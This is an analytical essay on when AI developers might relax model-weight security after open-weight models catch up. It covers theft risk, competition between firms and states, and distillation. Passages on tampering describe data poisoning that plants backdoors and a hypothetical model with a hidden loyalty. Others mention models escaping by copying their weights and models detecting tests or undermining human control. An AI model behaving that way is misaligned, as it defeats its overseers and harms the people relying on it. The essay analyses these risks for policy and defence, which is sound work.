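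Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published later that month, reports that Anthropic's experts had described weapons development as a process that needs a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails. They expected AI to contribute mostly through repeated help over a long period, rather than through single facts such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic also acknowledged that stolen weights would give a thief "persistent and unfettered access", which is what such a project requires. It thus considered theft dangerous, but its argument was about which route to mass access was more likely.

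A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters. If N people have unguarded access and each independently has a chance a of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − a)^N.

If a is 1 in 100,000 per person (an invented value), ten thieves who keep a model to themselves create a chance of about 0.01 percent, while 100,000 people who use a jailbreak create a chance of about 63 percent.

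Anthropic does not mention open-weight models in its explanation of the change, but its reasoning applies even more strongly to them than to jailbreaks. An open release gives everyone long-term access to a model, and users can remove its refusals. Anthropic can look for jailbreaks on its own service and aims to strengthen its filters against new ones within days or weeks, but no company can do that for copies on other people's computers.

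If 100,000 people already have an open-weight model that helps novices with biological weapons, and ten of them steal a private model that doubles their own chances of success, the overall chance of an attack rises from 63 percent by less than 0.01 percentage points. For this kind of threat, theft can therefore become a minor concern before the open-weight model fully matches the private one. This holds only if the thieves keep the weights to themselves. If they published the weights and everybody's chances doubled, the overall chance would rise to about 86 percent.

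The argument for relaxing fails when a single capable thief could cause serious harm. A state laboratory with plenty of computing power could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research, whatever novices do with open-weight models. The theft would give it no advantage only if an open-weight model were equally good at that research, and even a modest lead could be valuable. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic therefore required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state-level thieves, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. For a model that could only replace a junior researcher, Anthropic argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI inside the company rather than theft. This argument is less convincing, because such a model could also speed up the work of a less careful developer.

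The biological argument has a similar limit. ASL-3 applied to every model between the first weapons threshold, which concerned novices, and the next, which concerned the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The danger comes mainly from mass access near the bottom of that range, but near the top a stolen copy might substantially help a few skilled people.

These differences suggest working out the benefit separately for each kind of attacker, i, and adding up the results:

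B = Σᵢ (p_weak,i − p_strong,i) × (H_stolen,i − H_open,i).

Attackers who could steal model weights may have little need for them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, or about ten groups with state-level resources, because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Novices could do much more harm with the weights, but strict security makes little difference because they were unlikely to succeed in stealing them anyway. A single average for all attackers hides these differences and could overstate the benefit of strict security, or understate it if one group is both good at stealing models and able to do much more harm with them.

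### Where effort reduces the most risk

Security staff, engineers' time and money are limited, so protecting one model leaves less for other work. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy called for safeguards in proportion to risk, with the strictest reserved for the most dangerous models. Suppose the developer in the worked example could spend its $40 million on protecting a newer model instead. If this cut the chance of that model's theft by 4 percentage points, and a theft would add $3 billion of harm, the money would prevent $120 million of expected harm instead of $8 million. This favours moving the money, provided the company spends it on protecting the newer model rather than saving it.

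OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, rests on similar reasoning. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards reduce risk less, so the company may adjust them. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. If OpenAI applied this clause to the theft of weights, staying more protective would require almost nothing after an open release, because published weights have no protection from theft. The requirement not to increase overall risk would then be nearly the only limit on how far OpenAI could relax its security.

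Strict security can also slow research, especially at small companies. Some companies at the frontier had fewer than 30 employees, according to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* by Painter (2025), policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One person told Painter that meeting the proposed requirements might mean halting the whole team's other work to build the security. A large company can spread the same effort over thousands of staff, so a fixed requirement burdens new competitors most.

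It is less clear how much security slows a larger company. Under ASL-3, Anthropic employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval each time they request access to the weights. The company also required more reviews of changes to sensitive code, but it used its own model to help with routine reviews and reported that these measures did not significantly slow engineering. The burden is probably greater at higher security levels, where researchers may have to work on networks without an internet connection.

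Google argues against higher security in several areas, partly because it would hinder innovation. Most of its reasons for expecting limited benefit, such as automated cyber defence, have nothing to do with open-weight models. If Google is right, very strict security isn't worth the harm to innovation even when no comparable model is available to download. Anthropic's May 2025 argument about jailbreaks and Painter's point about small teams don't depend on open releases either.

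Because these arguments are independent, new evidence can weaken one without weakening the others. Someone who relies on Google's view of cyber defence should reconsider if defenders turn out to adapt slowly, whereas someone who relies on open-weight models should reconsider if those models prove less capable than they looked. Opposition to burdens on innovation cannot justify relaxing by itself. Google recommends its level 4 security for models that can automate AI research, even though it expects this to hinder innovation substantially. An open release strengthens the objection to these burdens only by reducing the harm that security prevents.

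Painter noticed that after DeepSeek, developers increasingly asked what they should do if widely available systems could already cause a catastrophe. Painter expected companies to feel pressure to break their own limits because others had done so. Painter wanted any company that did to stop telling the public that it was managing the risk adequately. A developer that relaxes security on these grounds should likewise say that the overall danger has grown, since that is what justifies its decision.

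### Premises that depend on evidence

The difference in capability between the model that could be stolen and the one anyone can download matters most, but developers find it hard to measure the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Comparing two models doubles the work, because both need testing without safeguards and with the fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting that a serious attacker would use.

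The comparison can also go out of date. In its own tests, Anthropic left a margin in case someone stole a model and used later techniques to push it over a threshold. Those techniques might improve two models by different amounts, even if the models perform equally today. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and recommends repeating tests after material changes to training or tools. A developer relying on a match with an open-weight model would need to repeat the comparison after any such change to its own model.

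It is equally uncertain how much strict security reduces the chance of theft. If SL3 measures stop most criminals but few state agencies, dropping them exposes the model mainly to criminals, so what matters is how much more harm criminals could do with the stolen model than with the open one. If no affordable measures would stop a determined state, trying to stop one had little benefit even before the open release. Thieves may also lose interest in a model once an equivalent is free, which would lower the chance of theft under both strict and relaxed security and further weaken the case for strict measures.

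How much money a developer would save by relaxing security depends on what else it has to protect. A company whose only dangerous model has fallen behind open-weight models could drop whole security systems and the staff who run them. A leading developer would still need isolated networks, access controls and a security team for its newest models, so relaxing protection for an older model might save very little.

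## The case for holding firm because of what the developer's own models can do

Most developers have models that can each do several dangerous things, and the systems that guard one model will usually guard the next. The case for relaxing protection compares only one private model with what anyone can download. People who would hold firm for these reasons mostly agree that the decision should depend on how much risk theft would add to what open-weight models already pose, but they dispute the estimates of that added risk.

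### A thief takes the whole file

Bengio and colleagues call AI models' abilities "jagged" because leading systems do very well at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones. An open-weight model can therefore catch up with a private one in biology but stay well behind in hacking or AI research. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological know-how, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Someone who stole the closed model would have gained little in the skills the test measured, but would also have gained all the model's other abilities.

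In the worked example from the case for relaxing, the expected harm after the open-weight release was $2,000 million a year from attackers with the stolen model and $1,900 million from attackers with only the download. Strict security prevented 8 percent of the $100 million difference, or $8 million, at a cost of $40 million. If the private model is also ahead in hacking, and this lead raises the first figure to $3,000 million, a theft adds $1,100 million of harm. Strict security then prevents $88 million of harm, more than twice its cost. It would break even if the lead raised the first figure to only $2,400 million.

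A developer that sets security by thresholds can apply the same idea without estimating dollars by giving the whole file the strictest protection required in any domain where the model is still ahead. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations show how far apart the levels can be. For a model that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions such as central control over outside software and updates, to guard against opportunistic theft. For a model that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends roughly SL4, enough to hold off attackers backed by leading states. If an open-weight model matched a private one only on known weapons, the first recommendation would no longer apply, but the private model would still need roughly SL4 protection because of its research abilities.

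This rule can still be too lenient, because harm adds up across domains. In the worked example, a theft has to add $500 million of harm before strict security pays for itself. If the theft of a model adds $300 million of harm through hacking and another $300 million through weapons, the total justifies strict security, though neither lead would be enough alone.

A lead in AI research matters more than most because a thief could use a model that is ahead only in AI research to build one that is ahead in biology too. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that the other threats it lists, including new weapons, develop very quickly. Google thinks the theft of a highly capable model makes it more likely that someone will use it to reach other critical capabilities.

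Someone who favours relaxing protection can accept nearly all of this. The whole-model argument changes how a developer should compare the models, and it stops applying once the developer's model has no dangerous lead left. The remaining dispute is over which leads are worth guarding. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal list of thieves' motives, the AI security researcher Dave Banerjee doubts that a leading model's weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If it made research five times as fast, a country that was behind could steal it and overtake the leaders much more easily. But he is estimating what the weights are worth to a thief, and the harm to everyone else can be larger. The weights of a model with a two-month lead in hacking might sell for little and still let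 criminals exploit flaws that defenders have not yet found.

### Security for the next model

A developer that dismantles its security when an open-weight model catches up may lack adequate protection for its own next model, which could be much more capable. That protection has to exist before training begins, because partly trained weights are already worth stealing and nobody knows what the finished model will be able to do. Google says it applies security during development and, where appropriate, before a model reaches a threshold.

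Some parts of that security take years to build. In its 2026 work on algorithmic insights, RAND advises organisations that might eventually need its top two security levels to plan now for the parts that take longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the research needed for SL5 will take perhaps five years.

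Intruders can also stay in a network until there is something better to steal. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the people behind RAND's report on weights, Nevo describes how a Russian espionage group hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. The group then installed malware at more than 200 chosen organisations and had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. A developer could easily train a successor in that time. If it had relaxed security for the old model on a network that the new one shares, an intruder might already have access to that network.

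The best evidence for the next-model argument comes from Anthropic's experience with ASL-3. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's policy, reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old requirement made Anthropic build security capacity more aggressively. A rule about a current model therefore left the company better prepared for later ones. But Karnofsky also worries that focusing on weights, and especially on limiting how much data can leave the network, drew effort away from less glamorous work that protects against many threats at once. A developer preparing for its next model might not choose the measures its rules require for the current one.

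The main reply is that all this supports building security for the successor, which doesn't require keeping every old model under it. Moving old models out may even make the new one safer, because fewer people then need access to the most protected systems. Nevo gives a simple calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights and each is 98 percent certain not to steal them, the chance that at least one will is

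1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

With ten employees it is about 18 percent. These figures assume that employees act independently, and the 98 percent is only an illustration. Still, they show why a developer might not want the staff who maintain an old model working in the same enclave as the new one. The old model does need separate networks and login details, because otherwise an attacker could use its weaker protection to reach the new model.

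In February 2026, Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect weights against state programmes by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. If that is right, keeping today's model under strict security will not make the next one safe from the most capable states. It could still help against criminals and insiders, so the next-model argument is weaker but still holds.

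RAND expects protecting weights to become more important as models improve, while Alec Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, expects it to become less important. Muffett compares weights with the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and copied music and films, all of which people tried and failed to control. These cases show that control tends to fail eventually, but delaying that failure can still be valuable. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. He points out that if closed models turn out safe and open ones dangerous, this lead gives people time to issue warnings and prepare. A thief who published the leading model's weights would take away that time.

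### Dangers that an equal public model does not remove

An attacker can do harm by changing a developer's model without copying it, and the existence of an equally capable open-weight model does not prevent this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might write insecure code whenever it sees a trigger phrase. A more capable one might have what they call a "secret loyalty" and serve the attacker in every situation, without a trigger that could expose it. In their hypothetical scenario for 2028, Chinese intelligence officers corrupt a coding assistant so that it adds subtle flaws only to American software. Banks and government agencies use its code for about nine months before anyone finds out.

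In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky explained why tampering calls for a different calculation than theft. If only three of ten companies with similar models can prevent theft, a state can steal from one of the others, so the three companies' efforts achieve little. But if only three can prevent tampering, the world still has three models it can rely on. Each company that protects its model from tampering therefore does some good, whatever the others do or publish.

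Karnofsky concludes that companies should perhaps put less emphasis on preventing theft and more on preventing tampering. Many measures serve both purposes, but not all. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to subvert a model, and cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A cap on outgoing data does not prevent such poisoning, but checking the training data, keeping logs that attackers cannot alter and testing for hidden behaviour all help. The danger of tampering is therefore a strong reason to control who can change a model, but a weak reason to keep every barrier to copying it.

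A model might also copy its own weights to computers that its developer doesn't control. Google gives this as one reason for securing models that can speed up AI research, although it acknowledges that RAND's scale wasn't designed specifically for this problem. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked research into how AI systems might attack the infrastructure they run on as the fifth most cost-effective project in the field.

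One more uncontrolled copy may add little danger if thousands of people already run an equally capable model without supervision and the two models behave alike. But a model's escape is evidence that it has aims its developer did not intend, and tests of dangerous ability don't measure aims. Google sets a separate, lower threshold for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that it cannot rule out their undermining human control. It requires adequate security for these models but does not recommend a level. A cap on outgoing data slows an escaping model as much as it slows a thief, so a developer might keep the cap on a model that works autonomously inside the company, even after outsiders have lost any reason to steal it.

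Training methods are a third target, and a developer may keep them on the same systems as the weights. RAND found that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who stole the latest methods could save years. This danger remains even after someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, because that model might have taken three times as much computing power to train. The open model's developer would still benefit from the more efficient method and could use it in every later model.

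RAND treats security for methods as an addition to security for weights, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on internal documents, which a thief could then ask it about. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's other secrets. This is a reason to protect the systems that hold both, and a developer can address it by moving an old model away from its code and research notes. Strict control of the weights would still protect only some of the methods, because employees can reveal others in conversation.

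Google has similar reasons for securing models that speed up AI research, because such a model also helps a thief build future ones. Google fears that its theft could weaken society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, possibly for a long time, and that the thief might run the model without adequate control. Once a model can fully automate AI research, there may be no effective defence against what a thief builds with it. Unlike the danger of tampering, this danger depends on what is public. An open-weight model that was as good at AI research would already have created it, but one that matched the private model only in biology would not.

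### When the match might be wrong

A developer that relaxes its security is relying on a judgement that its model is about as dangerous as an open-weight one, and the tests behind that judgement can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Google says that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company put into testing them. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

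If the developer is mistaken and loses the weights, it cannot get them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that open-weight models "come with no undo button" and that people may discover a model's dangers only after someone has misused it. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer may not know about the theft.

Relaxing security by mistake costs more than keeping it strict by mistake. In the worked example, strict security wastes $32 million a year if open-weight models really do match the developer's, while relaxed security saves $40 million but allows $144 million of harm if they don't. A 24 percent chance that they don't match was therefore enough to justify strict security.

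A developer can thus believe that the models are probably equal and still be right to wait. Waiting is also fairly cheap, since three more months of strict security for further tests would waste about $8 million if the models really did match, and the developer could relax security afterwards. A developer that relaxes security immediately can undo that decision only if it restores the old protection before anyone steals the weights.

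The argument goes too far when people treat any doubt as a reason to stay strict. No set of tests can show that two models are exactly equal, so no open-weight release would ever justify relaxing security. The same reasoning would require the strongest security for every model below the thresholds, since the tests might have missed something there too.

Doubt about whether a model needs stricter protection can last a long time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without being sure that its model needed it. More than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that very demanding rules with modest benefits can do harm, because they take safety staff away from more important work, encourage people to follow the letter of a rule instead of its purpose, and turn others against safety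 measures in general.

The fact that theft can't be undone can also be a reason to relax security for an old model, if protecting it strictly uses up staff who could have prevented the theft of a new one. A developer that stays strict because it is unsure should therefore say which ability its tests may have missed and how likely it thinks this is. In the worked example, a 30 percent chance of a false match would justify strict security, but a 5 percent chance would not.

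### A model that is behind in everything

All these arguments are weakest for models that fall below the open-weight level in every dangerous domain, as many retired and small models do. Even Banerjee and Aarne, who want much stronger protection for the most advanced models, don't extend the same requirements to models that are behind the frontier or were trained on much smaller budgets.

Nevo would not accept a model's age as a reason to protect it less strictly. If someone can use a stolen model to do something terrible, Nevo said, it doesn't matter that the company has a more capable one a few months later. That is right, but the interviewer had asked about newer models in general, not about open-weight models. The reason for a developer to relax protection would be that anyone can already download a model at least as dangerous, and that may not be the case even when the developer's model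 is years old.

If a model is behind open-weight models in every domain, it has passed no capability threshold that they haven't, and its theft would add almost no harm. Testing errors are also less likely to matter when the model is far behind, though a domain where it is only slightly behind would still deserve a second look. The developer's next model is no reason to guard the old one strictly, provided the two do not share networks or login details.

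Tampering remains a concern if anyone still uses the model. For example, a company might use a small model to filter a larger one's conversations, and an attacker who altered the filter could let dangerous requests through. The small model needs protection from changes even though its weights are hardly worth stealing. A retired model that nobody runs doesn't need this protection unless the company brings it back into service. Before moving a retired model to cheaper storage, the developer should check whether it was trained on internal documents, because its weights may contain methods the developer still uses in its newest models.

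## How competition between firms and states bears on the question

A developer controls how strictly it guards its own weights, but not how well other companies guard theirs or what a rival government would do with a stolen model. Some people conclude that strict security at a single company achieves little. Others conclude that the leading model needs especially strong protection, because a theft could wipe out the lead that gives its developer time for safety work.

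### One careful company among several

Google DeepMind called security a "collective-action problem" in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), because one company's measures are worth much less to society if other companies don't adopt them too. Google repeated the point in its April 2026 framework, writing that some of its measures would reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations protected their models about as well.

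Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models and a rival state needs only one of them. If pⱼ is the yearly chance that the state steals company j's weights, and the five chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

If each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen (an invented figure), the chance that at least one theft occurs, P, is 67 percent. If one company cuts its own chance to 2 percent, P falls only to 60 percent. If the other four have already made the same cut, the fifth company's cut lowers P from 26 percent to 10 percent, which is more than twice as large a reduction. An open-weight release of an equally capable model has the same effect as a company whose chance of theft is 100 percent, because P then stays at 100 percent whatever the other companies do.

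The calculation assumes that the thief would be equally happy with any of the five models. A company whose model is clearly the best cannot assume this, because any other model the thief stole would be worse. The argument that others are careless is therefore weakest for that company, which also has the most to lose.

Google DeepMind called on all leading developers to strengthen their security together, rather than relax it, and to work towards common standards. If each of the five companies relaxed its security because the others might, all of them would stay at 20 percent.

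Governments could also pay for protection that benefits everyone. *AI Security Priorities* gives its highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. It also calls for public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially, since no company can deal with state attackers alone.

### Anthropic's conditional plans

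Anthropic used the same argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its old policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks that if one developer paused to build protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and put security at roughly SL4 among the recommendations.

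Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the exception for less careful competitors already made the old promises conditional. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections that it could lower, and it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections in place.

Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's change to keeping the old promises and relying on the exception. The exception would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Any developer that can relax security by pointing to an open-weight model has the same incentive. But Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing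 harder for regulation.

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on what its competitors do. Two of them concern models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large AI research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
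- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection. It will again delay as needed.

Under a broader commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is significantly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

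If a rival stole Anthropic's research-automating model, Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead, and its commitment to delay while in the lead could lapse. An open-weight model with the same ability would have the same effect. It would probably also end Anthropic's other commitment to delay, because the model's developer would struggle to show that it had the risk under control. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it has not promised to. A company that wants to keep time for safety work therefore has a reason to guard its most advanced weights even if its rivals are careless with theirs.

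Anthropic also describes how developers could need less security for reasons unrelated to open-weight models. It recommends that a developer of research-automating models defend its weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Members of the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, presumably because a member that stole a model would still have to follow the shared safety rules. If every leading state took part, the strongest remaining attackers might be criminal groups, and SL3 could be enough, but if one leading state stayed outside, everyone else would still need roughly SL4.

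Such a regime would need outside bodies that could judge each developer's safety arguments, and countries would have to harmonise their standards. It would also have to include the developers of the best open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave those models out. He wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of access to its market. He thinks China might cooperate on narrow, technical risks, as it already does against online child abuse networks and scam centres.

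### What a rival state would gain

Stealing the leading model gives a state something that only the leader had, whereas a the state's rivals also get anything that is released publicly. The leader may not know that it has lost its advantage. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make developers seek approval before they train advanced models, treats such theft by a state as the most worrying kind. It warns that because the United States was ahead in AI, a foreign state's theft of a leading American model would be "disastrous".

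A state gains more from stealing a model that is ahead of the ones it already has. The Chinese government would gain little ability from an American model that only equalled an open-weight model from a Chinese company. It could still study the stolen copy for weaknesses in a system that American businesses and agencies rely on, which it could not do with a different model of equal ability.

The safety argument for protecting a lead is that a lead gives the developer time to test its models. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and wants to spend four months testing a model before using it to build the next one. It can finish the tests and still be ahead. But if a rival steals the model, gets it running in a month and skips the tests, the developer would finish testing three months behind. It then has to choose between testing less and losing the lead.

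This matters most for a model that can do AI research by itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of such a model, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace, and anyone who stole the model's weights and had enough computing power could speed up their own research in the same way.

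Hendrycks and colleagues also expect competition to make governments reckless. Officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. If one country caught up with another by stealing model weights, both could face more pressure to take such risks.

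### Doubts about protecting a lead

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think AI companies should try to make their weights safe from rival superpowers. They think the attempt would fail, damage American competitiveness and make conflict more likely. Closing every route for espionage could take years of extreme focus. Companies would have to do without many of their best researchers, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

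They also object to pursuing a decisive lead at all, because a state that saw its rival close to dominating the world through AI, or close to losing control of it, would sabotage the project before it finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their example ladder of hostile acts, they rank stealing weights with covert attacks on training runs, one step above ordinary spying and below open cyberattacks. Trying to shield a project from all these acts could look like preparing to seek dominance.

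Hendrycks and colleagues would instead protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who might leak a model because they believe in open access, which is close to RAND's SL3. They think publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, since terrorists would get it too and nobody could take it back. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist.

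The position of Hendrycks and colleagues supports some relaxation of weight protection, though they don't discuss it. If terrorists can already download a model that is as good at virology as a private one, keeping the private one from them achieves little in that domain. The same reasoning does not make it safe for another state to have a model that automates AI research. They argue that a single loss of control anywhere would endanger everyone, and a theft adds one more project where it could happen. If each project had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of two projects would do so is 19 percent.

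A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses some of the extra time for safety work. Anthropic's commitment to delay covers only Anthropic and ends if the company loses its lead. Developers also have commercial reasons to stay ahead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026 to extend the lead over China. Rivals who see such efforts may work faster, so the time gained could be shorter than it looked.

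The objection is stronger against racing for dominance than against protecting weights. A government can reassure its rivals about a project without letting them copy the model. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems could inspect a project on site and report only whether it was building a destabilising model. Their point about cost is harder to answer, because a company that cannot stop a superpower from stealing its weights gains little time for safety work by trying.

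### How theft could lower the requirement

If one developer relaxes its security, others could find it easier to justify doing the same. Once open-weight models have caught up, a developer might weaken its protection and have its weights stolen. The thief could publish them, or use them to train a model that somebody else publishes. Open-weight models would then be more capable, so other developers could say that their own models add little risk and weaken their protection too.

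Some of these steps have happened separately, but there is no public evidence of the whole sequence. The European exemption and Google's framework already allow a developer to relax protection because of a public model. Anthropic's clearest reduction in protection came in May 2025, when it narrowed its ASL-3 standard for other reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, but no confirmed theft of weights. The 2023 leak from Meta shows that a model can spread publicly against its developer's wishes, but the leak did not result from a decision to relax protection.

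Whether stolen weights are published depends on who steals them. An insider who believes in open access would publish them at once. A state would have reason to keep them secret, to preserve its advantage and to hide how it got in. It might still let its own companies train on the stolen model's outputs, without the query limits that the original developer imposes. If one of those companies then published its model, outsiders might never learn that a theft had made open-weight models more capable.

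Whether the process can keep going depends on how exactly developers compare the models. Let O be the open-weight level in one domain and a the ability of the private model. If developers relax security only when a ≤ O, stealing and publishing the private model leaves the level at

max(O, a) = O.

The process stops there, because the thief has published nothing better than what people could already download. If developers also relax protection for models slightly ahead of open-weight ones, by up to a margin d, one theft can raise the open-weight level by as much as d if the thief publishes the weights. The rule then covers stronger models, and the process can repeat.

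A strict comparison therefore removes most of this danger, while an approximate one, such as Google's "not meaningfully different", leaves some of it. If a developer misjudged its own model's lead, the effect could be the same as allowing a margin.

Security can also decline without any theft or open release if companies set their protections by comparison with one another, as Google's framework allows. If every company did this, one company's reduction would justify the next. Anthropic's commitment to copy better protections at similar cost pushes toward stronger security, if companies can see their competitors' protections.

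### Distillation: copying without stealing the weights

Weight security cannot prevent distillation, because training a model on another model's answers doesn't require access to that model's weights. Companies sell those answers to customers, so only deployment safeguards can help, such as customer checks, query limits and restrictions on access to the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Distillation became a subject of dispute between governments in 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax early that year of distilling their models on a large scale. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. TechRadar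 reported that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The agencies listed the models they said each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said the extraction had been going on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) describes some of the alleged methods, which included sending requests by several routes to get around restrictions and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. CyberScoop adds that the agencies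 considered this practice, known as distillation, the core of the companies' development strategy.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the US accusations of distillation unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

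Good evidence shows that Chinese developers learn from American models, but not how much they gain. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' answers in training, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has also blamed seven Chinese laboratories for distillation campaigns against Claude. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the U.S. agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI overall.

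The American response has combined technical defences with limits on computing power. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. By mid-October the government had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, over distillation. A proposal in Just Security calls for using that list and then sanctions, because companies' own defences have proved insufficient.

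In November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule as American companies tightened their defences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two together as a serious threat to Chinese developers. The new restrictions on overseas data centres and the blocks on distillation are delaying models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

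Where distillation works well, it strengthens the case for relaxing weight security. If competitors can copy most of a model's dangerous abilities through its public service, strict weight security keeps those abilities from them for only a short time. The developer might protect its lead better by moving staff from guarding the weights to detecting distillation. Distillation can also reduce how much security a developer needs, even if no one steals the weights. If a competitor buys access to the developer's model, trains its own model on the answers and publishes the result, the developer's model is then no more capable than a public one.

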